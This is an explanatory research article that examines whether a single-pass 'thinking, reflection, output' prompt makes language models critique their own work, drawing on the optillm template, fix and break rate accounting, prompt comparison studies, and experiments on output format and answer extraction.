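# Does a single-pass prompt with thinking, reflection and output sections make language models criticise their own work?

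## What the prompt asks for and what would count as self-critique

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a large language model before it responds. Since 2024 developers have shared a prompt, called the "three-part prompt" here, that instructs the model to divide a single response into labelled sections for step-by-step thinking, a reflection that checks the thinking for errors, and a final output. If the model reviews its work before committing to an answer, the user gets a checked answer in one somewhat longer response, with no second request and no retraining. It is harder to establish whether the model does review its work, because accuracy can rise for several reasons that involve no review.

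The prompt builds on the older technique of adding an instruction such as "think step by step" to get a model to write out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Reasoning models don't need this instruction because their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding good results), to write long reasoning before they answer. According to Real Python's *chain of thought (CoT)*, vendors now advise against explicit step-by-step prompts for these models.

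### The template and the software around it

The usual wording of the prompt comes from *optillm*, an open-source program that sits between an application and a language model and applies techniques meant to improve the answers. Its early documentation, which includes logs from September 2024, lists this technique as "CoT with Reflection". On 17 September 2024, a GitHub user, davidmezzetti (2024), posted the full prompt and credited it to optillm's source file. The prompt asks the model to think the problem through in the thinking section, use the reflection section to check that thinking for errors or possible improvements, make any adjustments the reflection calls for, and give a concise final answer in the output section.

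Software then discards most of this. The code in davidmezzetti's copy keeps only the text between the output section's opening and closing labels, or everything after the opening label if the closing one is missing. If the opening label is missing, the code returns the whole response, including the reasoning. optillm also hides the reasoning unless the user changes a setting, so most people who use the prompt never read a reflection.

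The template puts the reflection inside the thinking section, so the model reasons, reflects, notes its adjustments, and only then closes the thinking section and begins the output. The template also forbids any part of the final answer in the thinking or the reflection. A model that followed this rule exactly would start reflecting before it had stated a draft answer (the answer it has reached by that point), so it would have only its written working to criticise. The rule is hard to follow on an arithmetic problem, because the last line of the working is the answer. On an open-ended question, the model may have little more than a plan to reflect on.

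The instruction to reflect is also unconditional. Ollama's page for Reflection 70B, the model that popularised the tags, describes a reflection as a signal that the model has caught an error. Under the optillm wording, the model writes a reflection every time, so the presence of one doesn't indicate whether the model has caught an error.

The prompt spread quickly, with little evidence behind it. The *txtai Reflection Chatbot*, a public demonstration, uses the same text and extraction code. Argilla's *TextGenerationWithCotReflection* packages the same sequence of steps as a task in distilabel, a library for generating datasets with language models. Argilla writes in its documentation that the method "usually helps" accuracy but produces more text and slows responses, and it gives no figures. Asankhaya Sharma's *OptiLLM* still offers the technique in version 0.3.12. Its package page has long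 benchmark tables for other methods but no result for this one.

### How a single pass works

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the text so far; the software picks one, appends it, and the model repeats the calculation. The three-part prompt runs as a single pass, one uninterrupted generation with no second call to the model and no outside input between the sections. Write *x* for the instructions and the question, *r* for the reasoning, *s* for the reflection and *y* for the output. The probability of the whole response is then

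P(*r*, *s*, *y* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) × P(*s* | *x*, *r*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*, *s*),

where the bar means "given". The model produces its reflection from the very reasoning it is supposed to judge, and its output from the reasoning and the reflection together.

The model cannot erase anything, so a mistake in the reasoning stays in the context and later text can only override it. The same model writes the reasoning and judges it. This matters if models have a self-correction blind spot, meaning that they fail to correct errors in their own text that they do correct when the same errors come from someone else. The instruction to reflect is also part of *x*, so it is present while the model reasons and may change the draft, for better or worse, before the reflection begins.

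In both of the invented runs below, the model has to work out how many rolls a bakery has left after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 29. The right answer is 55, but the model makes the same multiplication mistake in both runs.

| Part of the response | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 7 × 12 = 74 rolls; 74 − 29 = 45 | 7 × 12 = 74 rolls; 74 − 29 = 45 |
| Reflection | 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, which makes 84, so 74 is wrong | Multiplying the trays and subtracting the sales is the right method; no errors found |
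| Adjustment | 84 − 29 = 55 | None |
| Output | 55 | 45 |

The reflection in Run B is confirmatory, meaning that it leaves the draft answer unchanged. It reads like a check because it describes the method correctly and gives a verdict, but the model never redid the multiplication and could have written the same words after a correct draft.

The bakery example is also an easy case. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) classified errors by type and found that calculation mistakes made up 62% of errors by GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper hypothesises that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, in setting up the problem or in logic, and that these are harder to correct on a second look. Recalculating 7 × 12 would not have helped if the model had misread the question.

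### Four explanations for a gain

If a developer adds the three-part prompt and the model's test score rises, the simplest explanation is that the thinking and reflection sections made the model write out more working, which often helps on its own. The results in *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (2024) fit this explanation, since reflection could improve reasoning when the initial response was simple but could not improve on chain-of-thought prompting. That study used a separate prompt for the reflection, so its evidence about a single pass is indirect.

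Formatting could also raise scores. A scoring program has to find an answer before it can mark it, and a clearly labelled output section may help it find correct answers it would otherwise miss. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which covers 29 models with public weights, shows that the way software processes responses can matter a good deal. OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of 1,319 school arithmetic problems both before and after revision. The unchanged score may partly reflect the software, which kept the original answer by default in 432 cases because the model gave no explicit instruction to keep or change it.

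A reflection also gives the model a chance to answer again, and the new answer may differ because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. Replacing the old answer with a new one doesn't improve accuracy on average. If a model gets a question right with probability *q* on each independent attempt, it goes from wrong to right with probability (1 − *q*)*q* and from right to wrong with the same probability, *q*(1 − *q*). A second attempt helps only if it is better than the first or if something chooses well between the two. Self-consistency is a method that makes this choice by having software sample several independent answers and keep the most common one. A model that can see both of its attempts might choose the one to which it assigns a higher probability, and so improve its score without diagnosing any error.

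Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested this possibility directly, though with two calls to the model instead of a single pass. Five models answered each question, then answered it again either afresh or with their first response in view. The researchers repeated the comparison ten times. On a four-option mathematics benchmark, four of the models did no better or worse with the earlier answer in view, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 82.9% to 80.9%. Tao and colleagues conclude that reflection on such tasks amounts to answering again. They also write that no model gained significantly on any task, but their table shows an exception in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 53.0% to 54.8% on questions about the order of events.

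They also argue on theoretical grounds that a model with no outside information cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right answer by rereading its own output. The argument does not rule this out. A chain of thought adds no outside information either, yet it helps because the model has not yet worked out everything that follows from the question. Rechecking a multiplication could help for the same reason.

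The prompt's wording calls for error detection followed by repair, as in Run A, and these are separate abilities. A 2024 survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found that models were weaker at detection. They could refine their responses when they had reliable feedback, but struggled to produce such feedback on their own work. Tao and colleagues found that models had trouble with repair as well. When a model was told that its answer to a four-option question was wrong, the share of new answers that were right ranged from about 17% for Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large to 41% for DeepSeek-R1. Picking at random among the three remaining options would have scored 33%.

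### Three tests for self-critique

A useful definition of self-critique has to exclude the other explanations. Three conditions rule out most of them: the reflection flags wrong drafts more often than right ones, the changes to the answer are selective, and the final answer depends on the content of the reflection.

To test the flagging, a researcher must first decide which sentences count as reflection. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) counts a step only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning and monitors, evaluates or revises it. This excludes further calculation, however careful. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) provides two suitable measures, the share of incorrect responses that the model flags for correction and the share of correct responses that it preserves. Both are needed because a model that approved everything would preserve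 every correct response but catch no errors.

Selectivity means correcting wrong answers while keeping right ones, so a greater readiness to change answers is not enough. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared a prompt that simply asked Llama 3 8B the question again with one that urged it to look for mistakes. The critical prompt made the model more willing to change its answers but no better at choosing which ones to change. Averaged over three benchmarks, it raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 29.3% to 48.7%, but lowered the share of right answers kept from 90.9% to 67.8%.

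Tao and colleagues found that models revised wrong answers on their mathematics benchmark roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, and took this as a sign that the models detect their errors. But a model could produce the same pattern by answering again without checking its draft. If it gets a question right nine times in ten, a new attempt will differ from a right draft one time in ten and from a wrong draft at least nine times in ten. The revision rates should therefore be compared with how often answers change when the model answers again without seeing its draft.

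One can test whether the output depends on the reflection by altering the text and letting the model continue. In Run A, this means replacing the reflection with the approving one from Run B, deleting the adjustment, and generating the output again. If the model still answers 55, it found the right answer another way, perhaps by redoing the sum as it wrote the output, and did not need the original reflection. If it answers 45, the right answer in Run A depended on the original reflection.

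These tests are functional. *Self-Reflective Chain-of-Thought (SRCoT)* (2026) treats self-reflection in roughly the same way, as a system monitoring its own draft and then acting on what it finds, for example by revising, and expressly makes no claim about an inner cognitive faculty. Passing all three tests would show that a model's reflections function as criticism, but not whether the model is aware of anything.

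### Counting fixes and breaks

A reflection can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, and the balance depends heavily on how many of each there were to begin with. Let *p* be the draft accuracy, the share of questions on which the draft answer is right. Let *f* be the fix rate, the share of wrong drafts that become right after reflection, and *h* the break rate, the share of right drafts that become wrong. Then

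final accuracy = *p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The first term counts the correct drafts that stay correct, and the second counts the wrong drafts that the model corrects. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds exactly for any set of questions with both the draft and the final answer recorded. Yang and colleagues published it in 2024 as a weighted sum, and *Correction and Corruption* (Zhang and Reitich, 2026) gives equivalent versions with different names for the two rates.

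If *p* = 0.70, *f* = 0.10 and *h* = 0.05, then out of 1,000 questions, 700 have right drafts and 300 have wrong ones. Reflection breaks 35 of the right drafts and fixes 30 of the wrong ones, which leaves 695 right answers. Accuracy falls from 70% to 69.5%, even though the fix rate is twice the break rate.

Reflection helps only when the fixes outnumber the breaks, that is, when (1 − *p*)*f* > *ph*. Rearranging gives the break-even condition:

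*f* > *h* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

In the example, the fix rate would have to exceed 11.7%. The multiplier *p*/(1 − *p*) rises steeply with accuracy, so a better model has less room for needless changes. Reitich notes that the multiplier is 3 when 75% of the drafts are right and 19 when 95% are right, so at 95% no fix rate can make up for a break rate above 1 in 19.

Figures from Yang and colleagues show the effect in practice, also using a second call that gave the model the same question again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. It changed only 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers, but it had so few wrong answers that it needed to fix about 47% of them to keep its original score. Llama 3 8B changed 8.3% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1% because it had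 many more errors to fix and fixed 44.9% of them.

The same condition means that reflection raises accuracy only while *p* is below *f*/(*f* + *h*), which is two-thirds with the example's rates. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds and derives an upper limit on accuracy by treating both rates as constant. With the example's rates, further rounds would move any starting accuracy towards two-thirds, lowering it if it started higher. However, the rates depend on the instruction and the set of tasks as well as the model, as Reitich stresses.

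Before-and-after totals do not show how often a model fixes wrong answers or changes right answers to wrong ones. Reitich reworked a well-known result by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K problems fell from 191 to 183 after it reviewed its answers. The model may have fixed none of its nine wrong answers and made eight right ones wrong, or fixed all nine and made seventeen right ones wrong, so its fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

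Most of these measurements come from studies of intrinsic self-correction, in which the same model revises its answer without tools, correct answers or other outside feedback. The three-part prompt is also a form of intrinsic self-correction, but most of the studies use a second call for the revision and so have a complete first answer on record. Under the three-part prompt, *p* is the accuracy of drafts that the model wrote with the reflection instruction already in the prompt, and it may differ from the same model's accuracy under a plain prompt. If the model scores 60% under the plain prompt and its drafts score 70%, the reflection in the example still lowers accuracy by half a point, to 69.5%, but the three-part prompt as a whole scores 9.5 points higher than the plain one. Researchers need the drafts to separate the two effects. The template keeps the final answer out of the thinking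 section, so getting the drafts may mean stopping the response just before the reflection and asking for an answer there.

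## Accuracy comparisons between whole prompts

The simplest way to test the three-part prompt is to give one model the same questions under two or more prompts, collect one response to each question under each prompt, and mark only the final answers. The scores show which prompt works better on questions of that kind. They show something about reflection only if the other prompt also makes the model reason, since a comparison with a prompt that asks only for an answer measures the combined effect of reasoning and reflection.

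### How much plain reasoning is worth

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of the reasoning instruction alone in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report. They put each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level biology, physics and chemistry, to each model 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly, without explanation or thinking, and another told it to think step by step, but neither asked it to check anything.

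The five models without built-in reasoning generally did better on average with the step-by-step prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by 13.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7%, but GPT-4o-mini's 4.4% gain was not statistically significant. The three reasoning models benefited less, with o3-mini improving by 2.9%, o4-mini improving by 3.1% and Gemini 2.5 Flash declining by 3.3%.

In a third condition, Meincke and colleagues added no instruction and dropped the required answer format. Many models still wrote out some reasoning. A model can therefore score worse with a direct-answer prompt than in ordinary use, because the prompt suppresses reasoning the model would otherwise do. If a reflection prompt beats a direct-answer prompt by ten points, the gain may come only from letting the model reason as it normally does.

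Meincke and colleagues also measured how many questions each model got right in all 25 repetitions, which a single response per question would not show. By this measure, the step-by-step prompt raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 10.1% but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 17.2%. Longer reasoning can help with hard questions and still introduce occasional mistakes on easy ones. A reflection section makes the response even longer, so it could carry the same risk even if every sentence in it were sensible.

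Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, compared more prompts under tighter controls. They tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice datasets, totalling about 4,300 questions, and extracted all answers with the same procedure. Their main comparison includes only the models they tested with all eight techniques, of which eight were run without built-in reasoning and four with it.

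On models without built-in reasoning, direct prompting averaged 48.27% accuracy. Five techniques that told the model to reason scored between 52.19% and 52.96%. The differences among the five were not significant, even though one added only a single step-by-step sentence and another had the model invent and solve three similar problems first. Repeating the question several times, which lengthens the prompt without asking for reasoning, scored about a point below direct prompting. On the four models that already reasoned, direct prompting averaged 70.84%, and none of the five reasoning instructions changed the score by more than 0.51 points.

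None of the eight techniques includes self-assessment, so *ReasonLab* doesn't test reflection. Three of them have names that begin with "Self", but the word refers to plans, background documents or example problems that the model produces for its own use. The results do suggest, roughly, that the thinking section alone could add about four points over a direct answer if the model doesn't otherwise reason, and almost nothing if it does. A four-point gain over direct prompting therefore wouldn't be evidence that the reflection section had helped.

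Preet and colleagues also found that the model's reasoning setting could matter more than the prompt. Turning on built-in reasoning raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, from 61.20% to 73.94%, but added only 2.10 points for Claude Sonnet 4. They tested these commercial models only with direct prompting, so it is unclear whether a more elaborate prompt would have helped.

### A critique prompt on the models of 2023

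Hebenstreit et al. (2024), in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*, included a critique. Between February and April 2023, they tested ten zero-shot prompts (prompts without worked examples) on six models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest. Each model answered 198 questions under each prompt, 33 from each of six datasets covering common sense, science and medical exams. The researchers set the sampling temperature to zero to make the output as repeatable as possible.

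Their self-critique prompt instructed the model to answer the question, critique the answer, reconsider the other options in light of the critique, and give a single final answer. Like the three-part prompt, it did this in one response. Unlike the three-part prompt, it did not instruct the model to reason before its first answer, so the model could pick an option immediately and have no written reasoning to criticise.

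The questions had between two and five options, and guessing pays better when there are fewer. To put them on one scale, Hebenstreit et al. scored the answers with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement between the model's answers and the correct ones, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores about 0. Averaged over the ten prompts, GPT-4 answered 85% of questions correctly on both CommonsenseQA, which has five options, and StrategyQA, which has two. If all options are equally common, a guess is wrong 80% of the time on the first and 50% on the second. The 15% error rate then gives 1 − 0.15/0.80, or about 0.81, for CommonsenseQA and 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.70, for StrategyQA. The published alphas, .82 and .69, are close to these simplified figures.

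The table gives the alphas for the self-critique prompt and two comparisons.

| Model | Direct answer | "Let's think step by step" | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .71 | .80 | .76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .61 | .66 | .58 |
| davinci-003 | .44 | .45 | .48 |
| davinci-002 | .41 | .42 | .38 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | .49 | .46 | .41 |
| Command-XL | .26 | .25 | .32 |
| Average of the six | .49 | .51 | .49 |

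The critique prompt scored higher than a direct-answer prompt on three models and lower on the other three, and the averages were equal. GPT-4 scored .05 higher with the critique prompt than with the direct-answer prompt, but higher still with plain step-by-step reasoning. Its best score, .83, came from a prompt that earlier researchers had found by automated search. That prompt's instruction to work step by step "to be sure we have the right answer" encourages care but doesn't call for a critique.

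These differences are small for the size of the sample. The 95% confidence intervals for GPT-4 all overlap: .69 to .84 for self-critique, .73 to .87 for "think step by step", .77 to .90 for the best prompt and .64 to .79 for a direct answer. This overlap doesn't prove that the prompts were equally good, and a question-by-question comparison would be more sensitive, since every prompt was tested on the same questions. But the scores are not solid grounds for ranking self-critique above a direct answer or below "think step by step".

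The position of the instruction also complicates the ranking, because Hebenstreit et al. put the self-critique instruction before the question and the two step-by-step prompts after it. When they moved the best prompt's wording to the front, GPT-4's score dropped from .83 to .79. That version is fairer to compare with self-critique, and it narrows the gap to .03.

The self-critique prompt sometimes produced responses with several answers, which Hebenstreit et al. excluded from the scoring without saying how many there were. A response is especially likely to contain two different answers when the critique changed the model's answer. The exclusion may therefore have removed some of the cases in which the critique had the most effect, whether it corrected a wrong answer or replaced a right one with a wrong one.

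### Prompts with a draft, a review and a decision

Wang and Zhao (2023), in *Metacognitive Prompting Improves Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested a prompt much closer to the three-part one, and their results are more favourable. Their prompt lists five steps: understand the text, make a preliminary judgement, critically assess that judgement, confirm a final decision with reasons, and rate confidence in it from 0 to 100%. They sent all five steps as a single input, so the model drafted, reviewed and decided in one response. The review is partly conditional, unlike the reflection in the optillm wording, because the prompt asks the model to reassess its judgement if it is unsure.

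Wang and Zhao used two baseline prompts that also elicited reasoning, "Let's think step by step" and Plan-and-Solve, which has the model devise a plan and then carry it out step by step. They tested Llama 2 13B, PaLM 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 600 examples from each of ten language-understanding datasets. The tasks included deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, drawing inferences from clinical notes and labelling legal texts.

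Metacognitive Prompting beat the step-by-step prompt in all 40 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the datasets, its relative gain was 4.8% to 6.4% over the step-by-step prompt and 2.8% to 4.1% over Plan-and-Solve, depending on the model. The gains varied widely by task. Average accuracy at recognising paraphrased questions rose only from 85.9% with the step-by-step prompt to 87.3%. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, the score, which penalises both missed and wrong labels, rose from 48.8 to 55.8.

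This is the best evidence among these studies that a single response that includes a review can beat a single response without one. Wang and Zhao weakened it by reporting the best result from multiple experimental iterations instead of an average, and they did not state how many iterations each prompt received. Picking the best of several results inflates a score and favours whichever prompt got more attempts. They also gave no confidence intervals. With 600 examples and accuracy near 86%, the standard error of a single score is about 1.4 points, as large as the average gain on paraphrases. Sampling error is unlikely to explain forty wins out of forty, but that consistency doesn't rule out bias from how they selected the results.

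Even if the gain is real, the assessment step may not have caused it. The prompt also asks the model to explain what the text means, give reasons for its answer and rate its confidence. For a legal document with many possible labels, explaining the text before labelling it might help a great deal even without any critique. Testing the prompt without the assessment step, or with ordinary reasoning of the same length in its place, would help to settle this.

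Wang and Zhao also gave the models five worked examples and compared Metacognitive Prompting with self-consistency, which took a majority vote over ten sampled chains of thought. The single metacognitive response still scored 2.2% to 3.5% higher on average. If the benefit came only from having another try at the answer, as the second-draw explanation holds, ten tries and a vote should have captured most of it. However, the worked examples for Metacognitive Prompting also demonstrated its five steps on the task in question, and a user of the three-part prompt supplies no such demonstrations.

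Their error analysis shows that the review can do harm. They classed 68.3% of the main errors under Metacognitive Prompting as overthinking, in which the model made a simple task too complicated. The other 31.7% were overcorrection, in which the reassessment moved too far from an interpretation that had been accurate. Their example of each type is a question about whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. In both cases the model first judged, correctly, that the meanings differed, then reasoned its way to the opposite answer and reported confidence of 85% or 90%.

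Both examples are breaks, but the percentages are shares of wrong final answers, not of right drafts, so they are not break rates. Wang and Zhao had an unusual opportunity to measure the break rate, because their prompt makes the model state its preliminary judgement. The responses should therefore contain both the draft and the final answer, but they published no count of how often the two differed.

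Wang and Zhao published confidence figures, which allow a rough check on whether the models could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They treated any rating above 75% as high confidence. Over all models and datasets, 55.6% of answers were right with high confidence, 32.5% wrong with high confidence, 6.8% wrong with low confidence and 5.1% right with low confidence. The models therefore gave low confidence to about 17% of their wrong answers and 8% of their right ones. This gap suggests some ability to tell them apart, but the models still gave high confidence to roughly five in six wrong answers after reviewing them. Some of the gap may come from pooling easy and hard datasets, since a model could rate its confidence lower on a hard dataset without knowing which of its answers there were wrong.

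The prompt in *MyGO Multiplex CoT* (Ji, Song and colleagues, 2025) is even closer to the three-part prompt, although it has no tags. In one generation, the model must write a chain of thought, review and critique its answer, correct any errors it finds, and give a final answer. The baseline is a plain chain of thought, which is the right comparison.

The measurements are poor. Ji and colleagues report that "logical consistency", which they define by counting valid connections between consecutive reasoning steps, rose from 85% to 92% on arithmetic and from 82% to 90% on logic puzzles. A model could raise this score without becoming more accurate, by rewriting the same wrong solution more smoothly. Ji and colleagues do not name the models, give the number of problems, or explain who or what judged the connections.

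The paper also reports that the review corrected between 12% and 20% of errors in the initial chain of thought, depending on the task. This is not the share of wrong draft answers that the review fixed. The paper gives no figure for errors that the review introduced, so the net effect is unknown. The worked example is no more informative, because the model only confirms its answer to a question that needed no reflection. It reasons that Paris is the capital of France, reviews this, and finds no errors.

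Other tests of prompted reflection are further from a single pass. *Enhancing Self-Correction in Large Language Models through Multi-Perspective Reflection* (2026) creates a separate reflection prompt for each of several perspectives on the initial chain of thought, so any gain could come from the extra prompts as well as from the critiques.

The entry closest to the three-part prompt in the benchmark tables for *optillm* has the same limitation. It is for CePO, a method that combines reflection with planning, repeated improvement and a choice among several responses. CePO raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 51.0% to 69.6%. By default, it generates three plans and picks the best of three responses, so this result is no reason to expect a similar gain from the three-part prompt alone.

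### What a final score conceals

When a response contains both a draft and a final answer, the marker must read the right one. Preet and colleagues measured how much this can matter. In their technique with invented example problems, the model had to answer each example in the same format as the real question. The first answer differed from the last in 72.25% of the responses. Reading the first instead of the last cut the technique's measured accuracy from 52.96% to 22.50%, while the same choice changed the other techniques' scores by an average of 0.10 points.

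The three-part prompt's labelled output section should prevent most such mistakes, provided that the model uses the labels. If it doesn't, the researcher decides how to handle the response. In *ReasonLab*, the software prompted the model again if it found no answer in the required format, and marked the question wrong after three failed attempts. This separates the model's ability to answer the question from its ability to follow the format, but the score can then include answers that a user would not have received from a single pass. Two studies could get different scores for the same prompt and model because only one of them retried or discarded malformed responses.

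Even if every answer were marked correctly, the final score would not show how many wrong answers a critique corrected or how many right ones it spoiled, because equal numbers of each cancel out. In Hebenstreit et al., self-critique and direct answers had equal average scores, which could mean that the critique had no effect or that it corrected many answers and spoiled just as many.

Comparing the two prompts question by question would show some of the changes between right and wrong answers, but not their cause. If a model answers a question correctly under a plain step-by-step prompt and wrongly under the three-part prompt, it may have changed a correct draft to a wrong answer during reflection, or approved a draft that was already wrong.

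## Experiments that separate format and length from critique

Besides asking for a critique, the three-part prompt labels the parts of the response, puts the answer last and makes the response longer. Researchers have varied these three features separately, mostly in prompts unrelated to reflection. Their experiments show how much scores can change without any critique.

### Labels and required formats

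*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported that models reasoned worse when they had to follow a format. The formats included JSON, which writes data as named fields, and XML, which puts each part of a response between an opening and a closing tag, much as the three-part prompt does. Each format had two fields, one for reasoning and one for the answer. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.99% in plain text but 45.06% when the prompt specified the XML fields. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.13% to 56.74%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash only from 89.33% to 88.20%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's XML score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points.

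Kurt, whose company .txt promotes structured output, replied in *Say What You Mean* that the prompts were not equivalent. Huang and colleagues have made the same objection to some studies of self-correction. One recorded prompt told Llama 3 8B to use a tool but never mentioned JSON or named the fields. With rewritten prompts, Kurt found that structured output did slightly better, scoring 78% against 77% on GSM8K and 77% against 73% on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names.

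On Last Letter, however, both of Kurt's scores came from a prompt that asked for JSON. Only one of them also used constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would violate the format. The comparison therefore measures the effect of enforcing a format, whereas the three-part prompt only requests one.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, matched the prompts more carefully by converting the same template between plain text and three formats. They tested GPT-4o on eight reasoning tasks and judged each of the 24 combinations of task and format at two significance thresholds. They found no causal effect of format in 43 of the resulting 48 scenarios. XML had no significant effect on any task. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 95.4% in plain text and 95.8% in XML. These non-significant results don't prove that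 the effect is zero, and the high plain-text score on GSM8K left little room for improvement.

The effect also depends on the model. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models with a simple XML layout that had a reasoning section followed by an answer section, which is close to the three-part prompt without its reflection section. Requesting XML lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 7.4 points on GPQA Diamond, 6.5 on competition mathematics and 7.3 on logic puzzles. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy changed by +2.2, +1.1 and −0.2 points on the same tests. Among the models with public weights, most of the loss came from requesting a format in the prompt, and constrained decoding added little.

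Part of that loss may come from shorter reasoning. About 71% of the structured responses were shorter than the same model's unstructured ones. The loss on reasoning tasks nearly disappeared when Lee and colleagues turned on built-in reasoning, so that the model reasoned before it started the formatted response.

Labels can also raise a score. On the logic puzzles, OLMo 3.1 32B answered 16% of the unstructured prompts with a guess and no reasoning. A format with a reasoning field prevented this because the model had to fill the field. GPT-5.4 nano scored 7.4 points higher on the puzzles when asked for XML. Lee and colleagues checked some of the failures on unstructured prompts by hand and found that most were real reasoning errors, not marking errors. A developer who saw such a gain after adding the three-part prompt might easily credit the reflection.

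Even a more explicit format request can help a recent model. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an explicit JSON requirement raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the same 2,160 logic tasks from 92.08% to 95.79%. Software could read all but one of the original responses, so unreadable JSON doesn't explain the difference.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, separated the labels from the instructions that usually accompany them. A short prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. A much longer one asked in ordinary prose for an account of the problem, the known values, an approach, and a step-by-step solution with verification. Two others asked for the same content in JSON or XML. These are the average accuracies on 100 hard mathematics problems:

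| Model | Short step-by-step prompt | Long prompt in prose | Same content in XML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

The long prose prompt, which asked for verification among other things, did not raise any of these scores. Requiring tags as well made no difference to Sonnet but lowered the other two models' scores by about 20 points each. Lee and colleagues found almost no loss for Haiku, but Fan's format had many more fields, and many of Haiku's responses reached the length limit before they were complete. GPT-4o-mini still lost 28 points with JSON when Fan allowed responses four times as long.

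Fan concludes that formatting competes with reasoning for a model's limited capacity. The scores are consistent with that, but they don't measure capacity, and Haiku and Sonnet did about equally well with the short prompt. There is stronger evidence for the remedy of having models reason in free text and then convert the result to JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss and about 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) propose a similar method within one generation, where the model reasons freely until a trigger token switches on the enforced structure. The three-part prompt also leaves the text inside each section free, so its labels should do less harm than a detailed form would.

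A format may do more damage when it dictates the reflection itself. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3-8B retried questions after an evaluator with access to the correct answer had marked its response wrong. The model either reflected in free text or was forced by constrained decoding to choose one of five error types and write a correction rule. Accuracy was 50% with free text and 38% with constrained decoding (p = .059), where the model chose formatting as the error in 96 of its 100 first diagnoses. The experiment used several calls and one small model, and the three-part prompt supplies no list of error types, but the result is a reason not to add one.

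### Answer position and failed extraction

A model that generates text from left to right can use its written reasoning in an answer only if the reasoning comes first. Some of the early performance losses from JSON output came from breaking this order. Tam and colleagues found that in JSON mode, which makes the model produce valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in all its responses to the Last Letter task, so the reasoning could not affect the answer.

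*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models did worse when they had to give the answer before the reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B lost up to 67% of its accuracy when it answered first, and scored about 23% on GSM8K. LLaDA, a diffusion model that refines all parts of a response in parallel, lost at most 14%. This suggests that the harm comes from committing to an answer before the reasoning exists, since LLaDA could work on the reasoning before settling its answer, even when the answer appeared first. The three-part prompt avoids this problem by putting the output last. If a developer compares it with a template that puts the answer first, much of the gain may come from the order rather than from critique.

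Marking software can create equally large differences. Kurt used three methods to extract answers from the same recorded Last Letter responses by Llama 3 8B. The score was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with a second language model and 61% with a more flexible set of patterns. The strict pattern rejected correct answers because of details such as hyphens between the letters.

Tam and colleagues argued that extraction errors were not the main reason scores fell under format restrictions. That holds for GPT-3.5 Turbo in XML on GSM8K, where extraction failed only 0.24% of the time. It is much less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku in JSON on the same benchmark, where extraction failed 60.07% of the time and the model scored 23.44% with the specified fields, compared with 86.51% in plain text.

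More recent studies have also had trouble extracting answers. Lee and colleagues first measured an average loss of 10.1 points from formatting on competition mathematics, then found that their software was missing correct answers in the formatted responses. When a language model marked the responses instead, the loss shrank to 6.6 points. In tests of models that read images, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) found that answers were harder to extract when the explanation came first. Additional training on the required format largely removed the extraction errors.

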